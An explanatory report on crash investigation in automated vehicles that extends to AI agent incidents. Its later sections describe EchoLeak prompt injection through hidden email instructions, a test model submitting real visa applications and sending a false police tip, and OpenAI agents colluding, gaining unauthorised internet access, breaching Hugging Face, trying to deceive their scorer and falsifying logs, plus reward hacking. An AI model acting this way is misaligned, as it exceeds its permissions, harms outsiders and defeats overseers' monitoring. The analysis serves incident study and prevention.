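Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did something similar for automated vehicles. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the narratives of 2,653 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and told it to code only what the text supported, answering "unknown" where the text gave no information. He then compared its answers with other fields in the companies' reports, which the model had not seen. The table gives the model's accuracy on each field for the crashes he could score.

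| Field | Crashes scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the crash was on a public road | 2,607 | 99.6% |
| Severity of injury | 623 | 97.9% |
| Whether the automated system was driving | 2,605 | 93.3% |
| Which vehicle struck the other | 1,604 | 86.7% |
| Type of crash | 1,685 | 74.4% |

Despite the 86.7 per cent figure, the model had a serious weakness. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model agreed in only seven. Jang had told it to judge by the geometry of the contact, not by fault. He attributes the errors to the model's tendency to follow the framing of the narratives, which the companies write.

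Jang's rule about "unknown" cannot recover facts that a company leaves out. Of 512 crashes in which the structured fields named a police agency, 237 had narratives that never mentioned the police. Of the 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, 20 had narratives that never mentioned airbags. Jang did not ask which function had failed, but a model following his rule would have to answer "unknown" to that question unless the company had chosen to say.

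Such answers would be more useful with reliable probabilities. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) notes that studies of language models as annotators report agreement with human labels but not *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Without calibration, a researcher cannot tell which of several thousand automated labels to check by hand.

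### A test that could settle the dispute

Agreement among analysts cannot alone settle whether a failure has one location, because they can share a mistaken convention. A better test would use failures whose causes the organisers already know. *ACAV* (2024) is a partial model for this. It planted faults in driving software, recorded the resulting accidents and checked whether its tool identified the right fault. The tool found 95.97 per cent of the prediction faults and 82.56 per cent of the planning faults, and never wrongly blamed either module. But this could not test the systems view properly, because each planted fault was meant to have a single correct answer. Even so, in 15 accidents linked to one fault, the tool also identified a second causal event, the vehicle going out of control.

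A fuller test would have three steps:

1. Plant three kinds of fault: one in a single function, a pair of small ones that cause a crash only together, and one in the way two functions interact, such as a planner that ignores uncertainty.
2. Give some analysts the full logs and others a company's narrative, without telling them what the fault is, and let them answer "unknown" or "more than one".
3. Apply each suggested repair alone and then in pairs, with many runs at different speeds and distances.

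If analysts with logs mostly agreed, and the repair they named prevented most of the collisions by itself, the first view would be right about that system. If they disagreed, or if several different repairs worked equally well, a single label would be misleading. The first step could also cover end-to-end models by retraining or editing one part of the network.

Planted faults cannot show how often each kind of fault occurs on real roads, so the third step would also need a random sample of real failures. The disengagements of the Volkswagen van running Autoware would be a practical place to start, because each has full logs and an expert's diagnosis that a rerun could check.

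## Is the human operator a cause or a condition?

Analysts can agree on which function failed and still disagree about whether the operator's failure to intervene was a cause or a condition. Some treat it as an error by an identifiable person who had a duty to act. Others treat it as a condition the company created, because it is the predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that seldom fails.

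The counterfactual test does not settle whether the operator was a cause or a condition. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe, so her inattention counts as a cause. But a colleague in the second seat might also have prevented it, as might a supervisor who had reviewed her videos. The disagreement is about how likely an ordinary, conscientious person in her seat would have been to notice the danger and act in time. If nearly anyone would have done so, the lapse was hers, but if many would not, replacing her would have left most of the risk in place.

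### Four forms of intervention

| Form | What the person has to do | Records that show whether there was time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Watch constantly and notice an error without a prompt | When the hazard became visible; when the car began to go wrong; video of the driver's eyes |
| Takeover request | Respond to the car's alarm and take control | Time of the alarm; time left before the hazard; what the driver was doing; first effective braking or steering |
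| Remote assistance | Answer a question from the car | Images on the agent's screen; time of each message; the agent's other requests |
| Change made beforehand | Correct the software, staffing or rules before the next journey | First report of the problem; test results; release dates; who approved or delayed the change |

Records of a supervising driver's earlier journeys can be as useful as records of the crash. In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla began to leave its lane 5.9 seconds before impact. On earlier journeys, the driver had twice corrected a similar swerve within two seconds, apparently near the same place, so he would almost certainly have had time to correct this one if he had been watching.

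A takeover request is useful only if it leaves the operator time to respond. Uber's car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, and Vasquez grabbed the wheel just before impact. A log entry reading "operator took over after alarm" would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers into thinking the alarm gave her time to respond.

Remote assistants usually aren't watching the cars they help. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo explains that its agents respond to requests from its cars and do not monitor them continuously. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. An agent can hardly be at fault for missing a danger if the car sent no request, but she can give a wrong answer, or a late one if too many requests arrive at once.

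Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help. Suppose 2,000 cars are on the road, each asks twice an hour, and each request takes 45 seconds. That would keep 50 agents busy. At three requests an hour it would take 75, and cars would have to wait. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an investigation that began in February 2026, says that all seven developers of automated vehicles questioned by the senator's staff refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

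The companies were more open about transmission delays. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. A quarter of a second makes little difference when answering a question about a parked lorry, but a lot when steering. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

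Some companies keep records that an investigator would need. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, records each session and links it to the individual specialist. Recording starts when the specialist opens the software, so an investigator would need the lorry's own log to find out how long it had been waiting.

Intervention before the incident is the easiest form to overlook, because the person who could have intervened was not at the scene. That person may be the manager who removed the second seat or the engineer who postponed a repair, and had far more time to act than anyone in the vehicle, often weeks.

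### Attention and takeover times

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to monitor the result, but even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle, which then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid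 it.

That finding counts against treating driver-facing cameras as the solution. It also limits what an investigator can infer from their footage, since a driver whose eyes were on the road may still not have understood that she had to act.

Attention also declines over weeks of ordinary use. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. After a month of using that feature, those ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start of the study. The group was small, but the drivers used the cars for their own journeys, which makes the result more relevant to real crashes than a half-hour test on a track would be.

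In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles, the cars issued 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the car to register. The number of warnings is therefore weak evidence of whether a driver was paying attention, and so is their absence, as the Mountain View crash showed.

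Takeover times are a separate matter because the driver gets an alarm. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 80 metres in 2.7 seconds.

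Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. Some of them probably saw no reason to hurry, so the upper figure is weak evidence of how long drivers would take when facing a crash. But a designer who allows five seconds because the average driver needs three will still give some drivers too little time.

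These results help to explain why better software can improve safety less than its makers expect. Suppose a system misses one hazard every 10,000 miles and its supervisor fails to catch 28 per cent of the hazards it misses. The car then has a collision about every 36,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, it misses one hazard every 100,000 miles, but the supervisor now has almost nothing to do and fails to catch half of them. The car then has a collision every 200,000 miles, so a tenfold improvement in the software makes collisions only five to six times rarer.

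The experiments are good evidence that a company should expect lapses from careful people, but much weaker evidence about someone who chooses to do something else. Most of the 76 drivers on the test track avoided the object, and none was watching television.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame after an automated accident tends to fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much that person could control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which crushes on impact to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

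One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a light in the control room had led them to think a valve was closed when it had stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. In both cases, control had moved to machines over many years, but people still assigned responsibility as if the operators had full control.

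Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, *liability sink*, for an operator who takes the blame for the behaviour of a system she did not create and may not understand. They also discuss the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. This helps explain why the nearest human is so easily blamed. At Tempe, dozens of people must have contributed to the decisions about tracking history, braking limits and staffing, mostly in meetings that nobody filmed, while Vasquez's contribution was on video.

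One argument for blaming the operator is that operators accept real duties. Uber trained and paid Vasquez to watch the road, yet her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. If nobody may blame an operator who ignores the task completely, it is unclear what the duty requires.

Porter and colleagues' test of a fair task separates two demands that both sides tend to treat as one. The operator may not have been able to stay alert alone on such a familiar route, but she could have left the show off. If she was watching it, she failed in her duty and the experiments do not excuse her. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers claimed, Uber had given her two tasks that competed for her visual attention, and Elish's description fits much better. The guilty plea did not settle which she was doing.

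The reply also doesn't help the company much. Uber had already caught other operators using their phones, so its managers had reason to expect a distracted operator even if each of those operators was personally at fault.

### Fault at Tempe and in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road in its probable cause for the Tempe collision and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. This ranking probably understates how seriously the investigators viewed the company's role. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chair, called the collision the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

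Three months later, the NTSB worded its probable cause for the Mountain View crash differently. It named both Autopilot's steering into the gore and the driver's lack of response, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. Both drivers were probably distracted by a phone. The Tesla steered towards the barrier and the Uber car failed to brake for a pedestrian, but both were errors, and no fixed rule determines where the human belongs in the list of causes.

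A jury has to be more exact, because the percentages of fault it assigns determine who pays. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report that relays the American site Electrek, describes a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

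In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee's share of the compensatory damages would have been roughly $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

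Like the NTSB at Tempe, the jurors thought the human was more at fault than the company. But Vasquez has a criminal record and Uber faced no charge, whereas Tesla owes about three-quarters of all the damages despite bearing a third of the fault. Most of that gap comes from punitive damages, which depend on how badly a jury thinks a company behaved as well as on how much it contributed to a crash.

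The comparison is also imperfect because McGee was a customer and Vasquez was an employee. Uber chose her shifts, her route and whether anyone sat beside her. Tesla controlled none of these for McGee, but it decided where Autopilot would operate and how the car would check his attention.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in November 2026. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The company has also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs respond that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects did lead to the crash (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he was misled,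 Tesla partly caused his inattention, and he is both a cause and a condition.

A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

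The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to just under $130 million and the total to about $170 million. If it based the limit on the whole compensatory award, which is about three times Tesla's share, the punitive damages would stay the same.

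### Waymo's cars and Austin's school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars in Austin began driving past such buses after stopping for them. The main cause at that stage was software that Waymo had released on 20 August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus and moved off to clear its path.

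The dates in the recall report show how much time there was to intervene:

- 22 September: first known event.
- October: engineers identify the behaviour while analysing a rise in such cases.
- 30 October: a safety committee decides on an urgent software fix.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installs the fix across the fleet.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November. It only later recognised the September event as the first such event, so it would be unfair to count all 44 days before the fix began as delay. But no passenger or remote agent had an opportunity comparable to Waymo's to prevent the later cases.

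When the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, including at least four after the update meant to stop them, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a later case involving a remote agent. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading pupils. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. Nobody was hurt.

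The agent's answer passes the counterfactual test, since the car had stopped and would probably have stayed put if the agent had said yes. So the trade magazine School Bus Fleet (2026) wrote that investigators had reported a "remote assistance error". That goes further than the NTSB, which had described the exchange without calling it an error or determining a probable cause. This is close to what Elish describes, though the nearest human operator in this case was more than a thousand miles away.

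Neither the lack of an American driving licence nor images delayed by a slow connection looks likely to explain what the agent did, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about both. Waymo's agents without American licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because the bus was still showing its stop arms when the car drove off.

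The report's other question, why the car followed bad advice, is a better one. Waymo says its cars can reject a suggestion from remote staff. But when a car requests help with whether a bus's signals are active, its software presumably can't determine the answer reliably, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. The safeguard is therefore weakest in the cases where the car needs help. Waymo could have required a second agent to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a school bus, though this would have made some waits longer.

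Deciding how much of this to attribute to the agent would require knowing what images were on the agent's screen, how long the agent had to study them and how many other requests were waiting. The NTSB has not published this information. It could list the agent's answer as the first cause if it follows its Tempe report, or list the agent and the software together in first place if it follows its Mountain View report.

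The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and the cars would have met far fewer buses then.

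## Do categories built for vehicles fit AI agents?

When Waymo's car could not tell whether a school bus was showing its stop signals, it asked a person. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may instead look for another way to finish its task. In 2026, agents that did this sent incomplete applications to a government visa website and broke into another company's systems. Engineers who study car crashes look for a failure of perception, prediction, planning or actuation, but those categories explain only part of agent incidents like these.

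### Causes in the system, the context and the agent's behaviour

The framework that Ezell and colleagues propose for agents begins with system factors, which stay the same wherever anyone uses the agent. There are four:

- *Training data and feedback.* If users rate agreeable answers above correct ones, for example, a model can learn to flatter them.
- *Learning methods*, which determine what the training reinforces and what the model memorises or forgets.
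- The *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations.
- *Scaffolding*, the ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages.

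Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of an agent and concern the task, the tools or the information. A request for "a concise summary" leaves more room for error than a request for three sentences. An agent may also have more access than it needs. In one case, a user gave an agent remote access to his computer, and it made changes that left the machine unusable.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent then does, whether in observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. The agent goes through these functions in order and starts again with each new task, so a long job may contain hundreds of rounds. An agent can make a cognitive error by doing its task badly or by doing a different task, as when a shopping assistant pressures a user into buying something instead of finding what he needs.

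### Matching the four errors to a car's functions

The two sets of labels look parallel, but each pair differs in a way that affects the diagnosis.

| Function in a car | Nearest error in an agent | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Observation | Recognising what an object is belongs to perception in a car but mostly to understanding in an agent |
| Prediction | Understanding | Forecasting what others will do is only a small part of understanding a task |
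| Planning | Decision-making | An agent may also have to work out which goal to pursue, while a car usually has a set destination |
| Actuation | Action execution | Worn brakes are an actuation failure, but a broken tool is a contextual factor |

Uber's software detected Herzberg but labelled her a vehicle, which engineers call a perception failure. In an agent, the same kind of mistake would count as an error of understanding, because the agent noticed the input but misjudged its significance. Pooling car crashes and agent incidents under four common headings would therefore mix different kinds of failure in the same totals.

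The difference in goals matters more. A car that misreads a road sign has incorrect information about the road, but it still drives to the same address. An agent receives its instructions and its information both as text, so a sentence on a web page can replace the task its user set. No vehicle function corresponds to staying on the assigned task.

The agent's functions are also harder to separate. In a car with separate modules, an engineer can compare what perception passed to the planner with what the planner did. An agent's observation, understanding and decisions usually happen inside one language model, as they do in an end-to-end driving model. The analyst has to infer them from the agent's actions and its *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before it acts. Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. They also cite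 research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

An example from Ezell and colleagues shows how uncertain the labels can be. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when the user encodes it. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, because the model does not recognise the request as malicious. But the model must have understood the encoded text well enough to carry out the request, so the fault could equally lie in safety training that covered only plain language. That would be a system factor and would need a different fix.

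### Which records test which factor

Ezell and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis and list the records that could test it. The table groups those records by the factors they relate to.

| Factors tested | Records |
|---|---|
| System only | System prompts; logs of the scaffolding; documentation and change logs; system artefacts such as code |
| Contextual only | User prompts; outside information such as web pages; details of each tool, including its version, permissions, state and errors |
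| All three | Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; timestamps and other metadata; configuration settings; access to the model |

The last two items are mainly useful for rerunning the incident. No record isolates cognitive errors, so an investigator who has only the agent's words and actions will struggle to tell a mistake by the agent from an effect of its training or surroundings. The division is also a little too neat, because it lists user prompts only as evidence about context, and an investigator has to read a request to judge whether the agent misunderstood it.

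Much of this material is private. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include the exact model version and an edited log, while developers keep the complete log for investigators who ask. This works only if the log still exists. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing.

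### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues try out the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails. Researchers found that an outsider could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. They reported the vulnerability, and Microsoft fixed it.

Public information supports a partial diagnosis in each category. The system factors include Copilot's scaffolding, which did not filter out the malicious input or stop the confidential output. The main contextual factor was an inbox that anyone could write to and Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

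The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Marking outside text more clearly might help if the model confused the two sources, but might do little if it recognised the commands and still obeyed. To find out which happened, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace, as well as the change logs for Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. None of these was public. In either case, the scaffolding was the obvious place for a quick repair, so a company can close a vulnerability without knowing exactly why its model complied.

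### The visa form

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted real visa applications. Hoefer (2026) describes the incident in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems.

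The contextual factors are the clearest. The task depended on a tool that was unavailable, and the test environment could reach the live website. A third possible factor is an instruction that did not cover what to do if the form failed to load. Correcting any one of these might have prevented the submissions, so each is a candidate for the counterfactual test.

To examine the system factors, an investigator would ask whether training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any available means, and rarely for stopping to report a problem. That is plausible but needs evidence from the training runs. The investigator could also rerun the test with the practice form disabled and a harmless copy in place of the live site, first with the same model and then with an earlier version.

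The cognitive error could again be one of two kinds. If the model took the live site for another practice copy, the error was in understanding its environment. If its reasoning trace mentioned that the site was real, the error was in decision-making. Observation and action execution are less likely to be at fault, since the model found a working form and submitted it. The applications were incomplete, but submitting complete ones would have made the incident worse.

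The nearest equivalent on the road would be a test car that found its track closed and continued the test on a public street. All of its functions might work perfectly, but an engineer would say the car had left its operating conditions and would ask why nothing had stopped it. That question is more useful here than asking which of the four functions failed.

The framework does not cover accountability, but accountability is fairly simple in this case. Anthropic set the task, ran the environment and itself reported the episode to the government. The harm was slight, so Anthropic mainly has to explain why the behaviour recurred over several months. Another event in the same disclosure raises a similar question. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic detected it only in late September. If a customer's agent had done this under a 30-day retention period, the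 log could have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

### Three inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

The breach that tested California's reporting law in July 2026 was far larger and led to three inquiries. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages through an internal service. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

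Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the attack to its model on 20 July, after finding login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI published its technical report in August. On the same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

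| Inquiry | Evidence | Explanation | What it could not see or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Events recorded on its own systems | An autonomous agent pursuing a task | Which model was responsible |
| OpenAI | Test and training runs, reasoning traces, security alerts | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, behaviour reinforced in training, inadequate isolation | Its process for responding to such incidents, which it is reviewing separately |
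| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Impossible tasks, large budgets, many agents at once, agents' beliefs about the scoring | How the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's response |

Both August reports treat impossible tasks as central. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may only be very difficult, but the pattern is strong evidence that agents with no legitimate way to succeed drove most of the activity. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

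OpenAI also examined training, which the outside team could not do, and found that agents had received rewards for solving tasks by unintended routes. In one run, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program obtained the original and copied it, and the reward reinforced that behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure. These are system factors in the framework's sense, and they make the agents' conduct look less like a sudden error of judgement.

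OpenAI nevertheless describes the breach as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own timeline makes "rare" hard to accept. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. By 26 May some had gained internet access without permission, which an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected service offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

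The advice of 27 June is hard to classify under the framework. Unlike Shappell and Wiegmann's system for aviation, the list of factors from Ezell and colleagues has no category for a supervisor who lets a run continue or a manager who restarts one. They say the list is not exhaustive, and such a category would be a valuable addition. Neither report fills the gap, since OpenAI concentrated on technical lessons and OpenAI's response was outside the other team's scope.

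OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but somebody would still have had to act on the alert. The new rules address this, since staff should now pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

OpenAI also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and scaffolding of the company's public products. This supports the idea that the same model can behave very differently in different settings. But the company calls the experiments preliminary, and the figure may describe other models because it had stopped running the main model on 25 July.

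### What the agents were trying to do

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had found another way to produce the required answer. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it.

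Hugging Face's account resembles OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. His description fits either motive, because Hugging Face could see what the agent did on its systems but not the reasoning behind it.

The outside team had better evidence on this point, because it traced messages to the agents that wrote them and read their reasoning. What the agents were trying to do affects what to repair. If they were trying to get answers, blocking access to the answers might be enough. If they were trying to make an impossible task look solved, developers would do better to remove such tasks, or to reward an agent for reporting that it cannot finish.

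In the framework, most of the agents made a decision-making error. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and they joined because it would help the group's research into cheating. But that label would apply to hundreds of agents and explains little about why they all made the same decision. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The other agents' messages were a contextual factor in each agent's decision, but at the level of the group they were the mechanism of the incident.

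### Finding the responsible step

An engineer can use a car's log to find the first wrong output, then rerun the event with that output corrected. The same method could find the step where an agent working alone opened the live visa site, but when many agents are involved, correcting one step may not change the outcome.

If each of 700 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 per cent. Removing any one agent, even the one that got in first, would barely change that figure. The agents at OpenAI were not independent, because they shared discoveries and reproduced one another's work, but their success still did not depend on any one of them. The effective repairs change conditions that all the agents had in common, such as the impossible tasks and the means of communication.

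The logs are also hard to analyse. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Jang's model similarly tended to follow the company's framing when it read crash reports.

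The team thought that a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no human could have read everything in six days. They also could not rule out that the analysing agents had deliberately misled them. They were more confident in the coverage of their data, because they had tried to trace 100 random messages to transcripts and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity.

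The agents' records were less reliable than a car's. Crash investigators deal with damaged or missing data, but they do not usually have to check whether the car rewrote its own log. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. The cases the team found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the outside team read.

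The outside team could not rerun the events because it had no access to the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either. OpenAI had sensibly isolated the model to contain the risk, but this also prevented the most direct test of any proposed cause. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a full investigation would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned repairs address its causes, and that this could take weeks or months. In this case, only OpenAI traced the misbehaviour to training runs, which is one reason people argue about who should investigate.

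### When the AI system is the source

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for developers who train or test highly capable agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the intelligence agency NSA, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

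Under the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI, where the agents came from, and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The visa applications were only a control incident, as Hoefer argues, because the model had not hacked anything. The false police tip would probably count as a control incident too, since the guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

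An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore count an action as instructed if it results from hidden instructions in an email. Under this definition, an EchoLeak attack would not be a control incident, even though Copilot would have acted against its user's interests. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* treats the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

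This distinction helps decide who should respond. A security team can look for the author of a malicious email, but when an agent submits a real form on its own initiative, there is no attacker to find. The distinction is less useful for finding causes, because in both cases the agent may have had too much access and too little supervision, so the same fix could prevent both.

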